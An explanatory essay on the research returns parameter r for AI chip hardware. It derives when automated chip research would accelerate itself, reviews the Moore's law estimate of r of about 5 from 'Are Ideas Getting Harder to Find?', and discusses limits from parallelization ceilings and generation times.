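# Returns to AI Hardware Research: Published Estimates and the Threshold for Self-Acceleration

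## What the returns parameter measures and how chip research feeds AI

AI hardware research designs and makes chips that do more of the arithmetic AI systems need per dollar. Better chips let their owners run more AI. If AI systems did the research, better chips would mean more researchers, who would improve the chips again. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965, arguing that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can.

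Good's argument leaves open how fast the loop would run. Chip improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress would speed up if a growing workforce of AI researchers outpaced that difficulty, and fade if it fell behind. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reduces the question to one number, r, which is how many times the output of research doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

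### Three routes from AI to better AI

Chips are one of several things AI could improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three routes to an intelligence explosion, each with its own delays.

- **Software:** AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways of using a model after training. The main delay is the training of a new model, which takes about three months.
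- **Chip technology:** AI does the research that gets more computing out of each chip, with no increase in the number of factories. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of new chips, which takes many months.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories. A new factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip research. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Much of the know-how in chip research passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and the experiments are physical, which makes automatic feedback harder to get.

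This section covers chip technology, whose returns are separate from those of the other two routes. Evidence about one route does not carry over directly to another. For instance, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories without any new discoveries, but a better chip requires someone to discover how to make it.

### Who improves chips, and what a dollar buys

Designers such as NVIDIA lay out a chip's circuits, and foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture the chips. Toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands build the machines that foundries use, most importantly the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. Improvements from the three kinds of company reach production at different speeds. A foundry can often start printing a new design without delay, but ASML must build a better EUV machine and a foundry must install it before it can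 improve any chips. Advances in basic materials science, which all three rely on, can take much longer.

These companies have several ways to improve a chip. Smaller transistors fit more circuitry into the same area of silicon. A better architecture, meaning the arrangement of the circuits, suits the chip to a particular job. Designers relied more on this specialization as transistor shrinking slowed. A talk at OSCER (2020), a supercomputing center at the University of Oklahoma, gave Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks, as one example, and counted 29 different specialized units in Apple's A8 phone chip and more than 40 in the later A11. Shorter number formats let a chip do more calculations at once, but with fewer digits in each. Faster memory keeps the circuits supplied with data, and better packaging shortens the distance data travels between pieces of silicon.

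A measure such as transistor density covers only the first of these. Price-performance, the number of computing operations a dollar of hardware buys, covers them all. It is usually measured in FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* gives an example from 2023. AMD's RX 7600, a graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that also does most AI work), performs 21.4 trillion operations per second and cost $269.99, or about 79 billion operations per second for each dollar. If the chip runs at full speed for two years before being retired, each dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

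*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines the "effective compute" in a training run as software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. If chip research doubles FLOP per dollar, the same budget can train a larger model or run twice as many copies of an existing one.

FLOP per dollar has some known weaknesses as a measure. It counts an operation on two-bit numbers the same as one on 64-bit numbers, a criticism made in *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, so part of the measured progress of recent years reflects lower precision. The hardware price also leaves out electricity. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA's B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as competing Intel and AMD devices and costs almost five times as much. Prices also change for reasons unrelated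 to research. A surge in demand, for example, makes chips more expensive while the technology stays the same. Davidson sets this last problem aside by treating FLOP per dollar as if it meant computing per chip. That is reasonable for a study of research, but buyers could see smaller gains in a shortage.

### Counting research effort

The returns parameter r is the number of times price-performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all past research therefore multiplies price-performance by 2^r:

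- At r = 5, price-performance rises 32-fold.
- At r = 0.5, it rises about 1.4-fold.

Cumulative research effort means all the research input to date. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* allows either inflation-adjusted dollars or researcher-years as the unit. If researchers' pay rises faster than inflation, effort grows faster in dollars than in researcher-years, so using dollars gives a lower r for the same history.

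This definition counts cumulative research effort because later chips also use earlier discoveries. A field that starts from nothing and spends $10 billion a year will have spent $100 billion after ten years. Doubling that total takes another ten years, and doubling it again takes twenty. Each doubling brings the same r doublings of price-performance, so progress slows on a flat budget whatever the value of r. A steady exponential trend such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) therefore needs research effort to keep growing.

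Because so much research has already accumulated, faster spending growth also takes years to speed up growth in the total. Davidson calculates that if growth in annual spending on chip research switched abruptly from 5 percent to 17 percent, it would take about eight years before cumulative spending was growing by more than 10 percent a year. Automation could instead cause a sudden jump in the amount of research done each year, which would raise the total sooner. A field whose annual effort has long grown at 5 percent has accumulated about twenty years' worth of work at its current rate. A workforce ten times as large could do that much work in two years, provided that ten times the researchers do ten times the work.

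The estimate of r depends on which research spending is counted as input. Davidson uses the research spending of the whole semiconductor industry, about $80 billion in 2022. He also considers a much narrower count, limited to chips for AI, and a broader one of around $400 billion, covering all computing and electronics. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that narrow measures of a young field often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. Since r compares growth in output with growth in input, the narrow count gives a lower r for the same chips.

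Useful ideas also come from neighboring fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) wanted to include the falling price of light as a case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, but they could not build a data series for the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed. Chips are better documented, but they also depend partly on work in chemistry, optics and software that no semiconductor company paid for.

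### The idea production function

Economists relate research to progress with an idea production function, in which the percentage rate at which a technology improves depends on the current amount of research and on how far the technology has already come.

More research raises the rate, though often less than proportionally, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for each other's results. The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how much of the extra effort gets through. Past progress lowers the rate, because the remaining improvements are harder. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how steeply. Erdil and colleagues use the form that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

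$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the level of the technology, measured as price-performance, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate. I is the research input at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.4 times as fast. If β is 0.1, each doubling of price-performance slows a research team of fixed size by about 7 percent.

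To get r from this, suppose that research input grows at a steady rate g_I and that price-performance has settled into steady growth at a rate g_A. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant as well. That happens only if the drag from rising difficulty exactly cancels the push from rising effort:

$$\beta g_A = \lambda g_I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{g_A}{g_I} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

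With the values above, r = 0.5/0.1 = 5. Under steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as annual effort, so this ratio is also the number of output doublings per doubling of cumulative effort, as the definition requires. The constant θ does not appear in the ratio. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which applies the same equation to software, notes that θ affects how fast growth happens, but r can change the kind of growth.

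When growth is not steady, λ matters in its own right. Rearranging the equation and adding up over time gives

$$A^{\beta} = \beta\theta \int I^{\lambda}\, dt$$

If λ is 1, the integral is cumulative effort and r is 1/β. If λ is below 1, the integral discounts years in which many people worked at once. In the earlier example of a tenfold jump in the workforce, suppose r is 5. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, five doublings of price-performance take two years. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, r is still 5, but the five doublings take a little over five years, because ten times the researchers make progress only 3.2 times as fast. Past data from a period of smooth growth would look the same in both cases. This seems to me a problem for anyone using a historical estimate of r to predict the effects of sudden automation.

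Sources also define r differently. Erdil and colleagues define it as λ/β, using raw effort, while the *Takeoff speeds report* defines it as 1/β and applies the discount λ to the effort instead. For λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the first definition gives r = 5 and the second gives r = 10.

### Why ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This doesn't by itself rule out a self-accelerating loop. Economists in this literature usually count a fixed percentage improvement as one "idea". In the equation, such ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but r still exceeds 1 as long as β is smaller than λ.

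By the formula in Davidson's report, each doubling of price-performance takes 2^(1/r) times the effort of the one before: four times as much at r = 0.5, twice as much at r = 1, and only 15 percent more at r = 5. Over twenty doublings at r = 5, the effort per doubling rises 16-fold, while price-performance rises about a million-fold. Companies met that kind of increase in the past by hiring. With AI researchers on a fixed computing budget, each doubling of price-performance would double the workforce, while at r = 5 the work required for the next doubling would rise by only 15 percent.

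Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the Bloom study, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find when the number of researchers is compared with percentage growth, as the study does, but questions why that should be the benchmark. For chips, the alternative is to measure the absolute gain in price-performance. If price-performance is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, the absolute gain from one more unit of research is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r − 1. When r is above 1, each unit of research adds more operations per dollar than the one before, even though each percentage point of improvement takes more work. The absolute gain feeds back into research because the number of AI researchers a budget can run depends on operations per dollar.

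## The threshold at which automated chip research speeds itself up

Suppose AI does all the research that improves chips, on a fixed annual computing budget. The idea production function then gives an exact condition under which the AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder.

### Deriving the condition

On a fixed budget, research input is proportional to price-performance, so I = cA, where c is a constant that depends on the size of the budget. Putting this into the idea production function gives

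$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}(cA)^{\lambda} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is still the growth rate of price-performance. On the right, only A changes over time. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as chips improve. If λ equals β, price-performance grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller than β, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Since r = λ/β, the condition λ > β is the same as r > 1.

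The condition does not depend on the size of the budget. A larger budget raises the initial speed of progress, but if r is below 1, progress still slows from there.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold differently, by how much the absolute pace of improvement rises when the technology is 1 percent better. Growth accelerates if the pace rises by more than 1 percent. With a fixed human workforce it rises by 1 − β percent, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, and the paper places semiconductors below 1 along with agriculture and other traditional industries. Automation adds another λ percent, because better chips also mean more researchers. The total, 1 − β + λ, is above 1 when λ exceeds β. At λ = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, automation raises the total from 0.8 to 1.8.

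*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in AI efficiency to growth in the population of AI workers. Cheaper computing has the same effect, adding researchers who don't need to be raised and educated.

### How long each doubling takes

When λ is 1, each doubling of price-performance takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long, which is 2^(1/r − 1). Suppose the first doubling takes two years:

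- At r = 5, each doubling takes about 0.57 times as long as the last. The second takes 14 months and the third takes 8.
- At r = 1, every doubling takes two years.
- At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. The fifth takes four years and the ninth takes eight.

At r = 5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, even with infinitely many of them:

$$2\,(1 + 0.574 + 0.574^2 + \dots) = \frac{2}{1 - 0.574} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}$$

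Price-performance would reach infinity after 4.7 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and economists call the date at which it becomes infinite a singularity.

No real process reaches that point. On this schedule the tenth doubling would take five days and the twentieth 28 minutes, while a factory needs many months to produce a stock of new chips. Physics also limits how much computing a chip can do. Forethought treats acceleration as one stretch of an S-curve, and gives human population growth as an example. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed.

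### What the result assumes

The derivation assumes that AI does all of the research. If some tasks still need people, better chips add AI researchers only for the other tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a case in which the share of human-only tasks shrinks too slowly. Productivity on the automated tasks rises sharply, but the human-only tasks account for more and more of the effective cost of research and eventually limit how fast it proceeds.

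It also assumes that r stays constant. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, r declines toward zero as chips approach physical limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a simple version of this for software, in which r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. They warn that this rule is very specific and could err in either direction.

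The rule does show why it matters how far above 1 a field starts. Suppose there are twenty doublings left before the ceiling. A field that starts at r = 5 stays above the threshold for sixteen of them, improving about 65,000-fold while it accelerates. One that starts at 1.2, their median estimate for software, falls below the threshold after about three doublings, having improved only about tenfold.

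A third assumption is that chip research gets a constant share of a constant computing budget. Moving computing from other uses into chip research would bring only a one-time burst of progress, since the share cannot exceed 100 percent. The budget could also grow if better chips earn more money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of economic feedback in a more general condition that covers several research fields at once.

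The equation I = cA also accounts only for using a better chip to run more copies of the same AI, but its owners could use it to train a more capable AI. Forethought assumes, as a cautious estimate, that this second benefit is as large as the first, so research input rises with the square of price-performance. The condition then becomes 2λ > β, which lowers the threshold for r from 1 to 0.5. The need for physical equipment and experiments raises the threshold.

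### Why a lower λ leaves the verdict unchanged

Steady historical growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, so many pairs of values fit a record that implies r = 5 equally well. Estimating λ and β separately would require data from a period when research effort suddenly jumped or collapsed.

The ratio r is enough to determine whether the threshold is met. If researchers got in one another's way more than an analyst assumed, less useful work went into past progress than the headcount suggests, so ideas must have been easier to find than they looked. The two corrections cancel. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, if AI does the research with no other inputs, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where λ is lower when researchers get in one another's way more. A lower λ brings this factor closer to 1 but cannot move it from one side of 1 to the other. Davidson and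 Houlden use a median of 0.6 for λ and list it as less important than r.

It does matter for timing. The table again assumes that the first doubling takes two years.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, λ = 1 | Time to infinity, λ = 1 | Length of each doubling relative to the last, λ = 0.6 | Time to infinity, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 4.7 years | 0.72 | 7.1 years |
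| 2 | 0.71 | 6.8 years | 0.81 | 10.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | never | 1 | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | never | 1.11 | never |

A lower λ delays the singularity by years when r is above 1. When r is below 1, it makes the slowdown gentler.

Under the other definition of r, 1/β, the threshold is 1/λ instead of 1. At λ = 0.5, the threshold is 2, so an r of 10 is five times the threshold.

The cancellation works only if λ is the same after automation as it was before. Suppose λ was 1 in the past and β was 0.2, so the historical estimate of r is 5. If λ then falls to 0.15 because the AI workforce is too large to organize, λ/β is 0.75 and progress slows. Nobody could have predicted this from the historical data, because they come from a workforce that grew by a few percent a year.

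### A ceiling on parallel work

One reason to expect such a fall is that some steps in research have to wait for others. In the standard equation, even a low λ allows arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory that assigns every available engineer to raising its productivity. However many engineers there are, productivity will not double in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one ends.

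Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how many researchers can do useful work at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which includes simulators that let engineers test many ideas side by side and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Better technology raises it. What happens after automation depends on how quickly it rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual result holds.
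- If it rises more slowly than that, but still fast enough, growth still explodes, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate but no lasting acceleration.

Adding a ceiling to the chip equation gives a rough idea of what "fast enough" means. Suppose the ceiling limits research and is proportional to price-performance, A, raised to a power ψ. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(ψλ − β), and progress accelerates only if ψ is greater than 1/r. Each doubling of price-performance therefore has to raise the ceiling by more than 15 percent at r = 5, and by more than 78 percent at r = 1.2. If r is high, progress can accelerate despite serious coordination problems, but if r is just above 1, even small ones could prevent it.

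The ceiling, unlike a λ that was always low, can change whether automated chip research speeds itself up. If Trammell is right, r > 1 is necessary for self-acceleration but not sufficient. He thinks history is little help here, because a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them in parallel. That difficulty could become the larger constraint when the number of researchers grows much faster than it ever has.

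Trammell mainly discusses AI software, where he sees two obstacles. One is that the steps of an experiment must be done in sequence. More computing power allows more experiments to run at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. This matters for chip research because a chip can offer more operations per dollar by being cheaper, without being faster. Even a faster chip would not speed up the processing of a silicon wafer in a factory.

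The other obstacle is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work. This may be easier for AI than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their code and experimental records. For this reason, Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but says that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. One test would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and see when extra agents stop helping.

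### The time it takes to go round the loop

The derivation also assumed that a better chip produces more researchers the moment someone invents it. But AI would have to design the chip, a factory would have to make it, and its owners would have to install it before any extra researchers could start work. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the time it takes to complete such a loop once the generation time. In a 2026 essay on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, he argues that singularities are harder to reach than the economic models imply, because those models leave out generation time.

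If every trip around the feedback loop takes a year, only ten trips fit into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so price-performance is still finite at the end, however large the gains. According to Ord, reaching infinity by a fixed date requires the trips to shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, while the gains from each trip must not shrink so fast that their total stays finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would shorten fast enough because they add up to two years, but trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, would not, because their sum grows without limit.

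Ord discusses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered what would happen if AI supplied the labor behind Moore's law. Each doubling of computing speed would double the speed of the researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one and the third six months, with a singularity after four years. In the chip equation, this is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Raising β to 0.2, so that r is 5, delays the singularity only from 4.0 to 4.7 years. Ord points out, though, that practical constraints limit how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips.

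A minimum generation time would limit progress early. With r = 5, a first doubling of two years again, and a minimum of six months per generation, the first three doublings take 3.8 years in total. The formula gives four and a half months for the fourth, which is below the minimum. If each six-month generation then brings one doubling, price-performance grows fourfold a year from then on. That is extremely fast by past standards, but it is ordinary exponential growth. The tenth doubling ends after about 7.3 years, compared with 4.7 without the minimum.

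Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. For chips, the minimum loop time could be long. His examples of loops range from seconds, for rewriting the instructions and tools around an AI model, to decades, for designing a successor to EUV lithography.

None of this changes the threshold for acceleration. With a fixed generation time, growth can still outpace every exponential if the percentage gain from each trip keeps rising, as it does in the chip equation when r is above 1. Growth becomes exponential only if that gain stays the same. Ord's argument rules out infinite growth at a finite date, but he thinks the model can still be useful. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away, a hyperbola may describe most of the improvement even though it fits for only a few years.

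Ord also cautions that a measured value of r is limited evidence about whether an explosion will occur. A value above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is evidence against it, but the outcome depends on returns at levels of technology that nobody has reached. Every historical estimate of r for chips has this weakness.

### The recursive reproduction number

A model by Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes the delay from the start and separates the threshold from the speed. It follows a small improvement in AI around the loop and asks whether its effect is larger or smaller when it comes back. The answer depends on what Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number, which resembles the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

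$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of research, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements build on themselves if the number is above 1 and fade out if it is below 1.

Burtsev wrote the model for AI development in general, but it also applies to the chip loop. If progress is measured as the logarithm of price-performance, a is λ and σ is β. When the whole gain is passed on, χ is 1 and the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r.

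The formula does not include the delay, so a slow loop has the same threshold as a fast one. The delay does limit how fast a lead can grow, because a small lead can grow by a factor of at most 𝓡 on each trip around the loop, however much research is done in the meantime. At r = 5, a lead of a tenth of a doubling could become at most half a doubling after one trip, whether that trip takes six months or five years.

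Losses along the way raise the threshold. If only half of the gain gets through, r has to be above 2. A factory that cannot adopt a new design, or a human reviewer who cannot keep up with AI proposals, would cause such losses. So would Trammell's ceiling, because some of the extra researchers would add nothing.

The speed of progress does not show whether a field has crossed the threshold. A large budget can produce rapid progress with a reproduction number below 1, and a field that has just crossed the threshold may look no different from before. Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback brings human-level AI forward from year 24 to year 21 and superintelligence from year 96 to year 74. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

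The model also covers groups of organizations that use one another's advances. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each passes on gains worth 0.6 to the other. Neither could keep the loop going alone, but together their number is 1.2. Chip designers, foundries and toolmakers depend on one another in much the same way, so the r to compare with the threshold is that of the whole industry.

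## The Moore's law case in the study of whether ideas are getting harder to find

Estimating r for the whole chip industry requires adding up all of the industry's research. Bloom and colleagues did this for 1971 to 2014, counting both the companies that make chips and the companies that make the tools. Their aim was to test an assumption in many theories of economic growth, rather than to estimate r. These theories assume that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this on cases with good records of both research and results. Moore's law, which appeared in a 2017 working paper and then in the 2020 article, became the best known of these cases.

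### How the study measured chips and research

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures output by the number of transistors on a computer's central processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. With continuous compounding, that is 35 percent a year (ln 2 ÷ 2). The paper assumes that growth stayed at this rate throughout, rather than estimating it for each year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" starts its measure of research input with the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms from around the world and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. The sample includes firms that were important in the 1970s but have since declined, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would have made research appear to grow faster than it did.

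Many of these firms also do research unrelated to Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues used US patents to estimate how much of the spending was relevant. Their narrow count multiplies each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. For Intel, this share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Their broad count includes all research spending by specialist chip firms such as Intel, and applies patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung. Some versions also halve the figures for conglomerates and for newer firms such as Micron, which concentrates on memory chips, because even their semiconductor patents may cover more than Moore's law.

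Finally, they divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of skilled workers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. They also converted spending on equipment and materials into workers at the same rate. The correction matters because a firm whose research budget and salaries both grow 3 percent a year employs no more researchers than before.

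### From 18 times the research to an r of 5

The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year, while transistor counts kept growing at 35 percent a year. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold. If productivity had stayed constant, the added researchers would have raised growth to 630 percent a year.

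To turn this into a difficulty exponent, Bloom and colleagues use the idea production function with λ = 1. Dividing both sides by research input I leaves research productivity on the left and θA^(−β) on the right. Each 1 percent rise in A then lowers research productivity by β percent. Since A grew 35 percent a year and research productivity fell 6.8 percent a year,

$$\beta = \frac{6.8}{35} \approx 0.2, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{1}{0.2} = 5$$

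Counting doublings gives the same number. Research effort doubled about every ten years and transistor counts every two, so each doubling of effort went with five doublings of transistors.

Bloom and colleagues also tried λ = 0.75, to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work. Research productivity then falls 5.1 percent a year, which gives a β of about 0.15, and r is still 5 (0.75 divided by 0.15).

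The choice of research series makes more difference. In the table, β and r follow from the study's growth rates by the same division.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
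| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

All of these values are well above the threshold of 1 in the simplest model. For r to be as low as 1, research effort would have had to grow as fast as transistor counts, by a factor of about three million in 43 years. No plausible mistake in adding up research budgets is that large. If r for chips is below 1, the error must be in the output measure or in the assumption that research caused the progress.

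### Why chips show the mildest diminishing returns

Chips have by far the lowest β of the cases below, even though few technologies in the study had a faster fall in research productivity. That fall explains why *A dearth of ideas* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary for general readers, introduces the chip result by remarking that "creativity seems to be slowing down" in the semiconductor industry. The figures below are from the 2017 working paper, with r again calculated as 1/β.

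| Case | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor counts | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of US listed firms | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Cotton yields | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Whole US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yields | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn yields | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Research productivity for chips can fall quickly even though their β is small, because the annual fall is β multiplied by the growth rate of the technology. Each doubling of transistor counts makes the next only slightly harder, but the counts double every two years. Corn improves slowly, and each small improvement makes the next one much harder. Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, somewhat more than research effort on chips. Transistor counts rose about three million-fold, whereas yields of the four crops in the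 study roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

For the whole economy, the output is total factor productivity (TFP), or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. TFP grew only about 1.5 percent a year, even though research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research because computing is useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips grew so fast that the research was worth paying for even as each researcher achieved less. By their account, chip research grew faster than research in any other part of the economy, and this growth pushed research productivity down so quickly. A field with the same β but less demand would have added researchers more slowly, so both its progress and its fall in research productivity would have been slower.

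One case in the study, cotton, has a lower β than chips when the count of research includes crop protection, such as pesticides. On this wider count, research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3 percent a year and β is −0.9, which would mean that cotton ideas became easier to find. The other three crops still have a β of 3.7 or more. The study gives no β for medicine because it measures medical output in new drugs approved or years of life saved instead of a percentage growth rate. The β for listed firms is also hard to compare with that for chips, since a firm's sales can grow for many reasons besides research.

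### Disputes over the research series

Intel's figures alone would exaggerate the rise in chip research. Research grew 347-fold at Intel, but only between 8-fold and 26-fold across the whole industry. Intel made up just 0.4 percent of the industry total in 1971, and part of its later growth replaced work at firms that had once been larger. Industry totals cannot rule out that some firms became worse at research while ideas stayed as easy to find as before. If that happened, the true β is lower than 0.2 and r is higher than 5.

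Another possible gap is help from outside the industry, such as a discovery in materials science that leads to a better chip. Bloom and colleagues reply that outside help would make chip researchers look more productive than they were, so the true decline in their productivity would be even steeper. This would not hold if outside help was greater in the 1970s than later, but they know of no evidence that it was. Their reply supports the finding that research productivity fell, but a steeper decline means a higher β and a lower r. Some errors in the size of the decline therefore matter for estimating r even though they don't affect Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that there was a decline.

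The wage correction could err in either direction, though both errors described here would make the estimate of r too low. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented. Average graduate income would then have risen more slowly than the price of a researcher of fixed ability, and the series would overstate the growth in research. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of graduate income. Erdil and colleagues, citing the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, point out that even a correction for wages may miss how much less productive the latest recruits are than the average researcher.

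Counting effort in inflation-adjusted dollars would lower r. If graduate pay rose 1 percent a year faster than prices, for example, effort in dollars grew 7.8 percent a year and r is 4.5.

### Transistor counts as a measure of progress

A transistor count leaves out speed, energy use and cost, and a manufacturer can raise it by making the chip larger. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes the law as the history of a manufacturing technology that has continuously reduced the cost of making electronic circuits since the mid-1960s. On that view, price is the natural measure of output.

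Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used cost or computing per watt, and say they chose the transistor count because it is the original and most famous version of the law. They grant that the industry has recently shifted its focus from speed to saving energy, but argue that their analysis still holds for the past. In slides from March 2018, they replace transistor counts with growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Research productivity still falls, 5-fold with the narrow research count and 11-fold with the broad one.

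The value of r is much more sensitive to the choice of output measure. If what buyers care about rises only with the square root of the transistor count, it grows half as fast, and r is 2.5 instead of 5. An r below 1 would require a measure that grows less than 6.8 percent a year, about a fifth as fast as transistor counts. An r of 5 for transistors therefore does not imply an r of 5 for price-performance, which other estimates measure directly. The comparison with other sectors has the same weakness, since it is not obvious how many doublings of transistors are worth one doubling of the corn harvest.

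Another objection is that research productivity, as the study defines it, does not measure ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased. They conclude that growth is what has become harder to get. Patent counts are also imperfect, since changes in patent law can move them without any change in research. But Bloom and colleagues had already partly conceded the objection. They call counting ideas as percentage improvements a convenient definition, and say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

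The value of r doesn't depend on whether researchers produced fewer ideas or each idea contributed less, because r relates research directly to the final result. The distinction could matter for automation, because AI that multiplied the number of inventions would help less if most of the difficulty lay in turning them into better chips.

### The assumption of steady growth

Bloom and colleagues remark lightly that there always seems to be talk of a slowdown in Moore's law. The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* takes the slowdown as real and attributes much of it to the unsustainable growth in the research that Moore's law requires. Bloom and colleagues argue that slower growth would only strengthen their case, since even more research would then have produced even less. But slower growth would also lower r. If transistor counts had doubled every three years on average instead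 of every two, they would have grown 23 percent a year and r would be 3.4.

Erdil and colleagues object more generally to dividing one growth rate by another. The method works best when research and technology both grow at steady exponential rates, and it can be wrong by a factor of three or more when they do not. In their study of chess software, the method probably overestimated r substantially.

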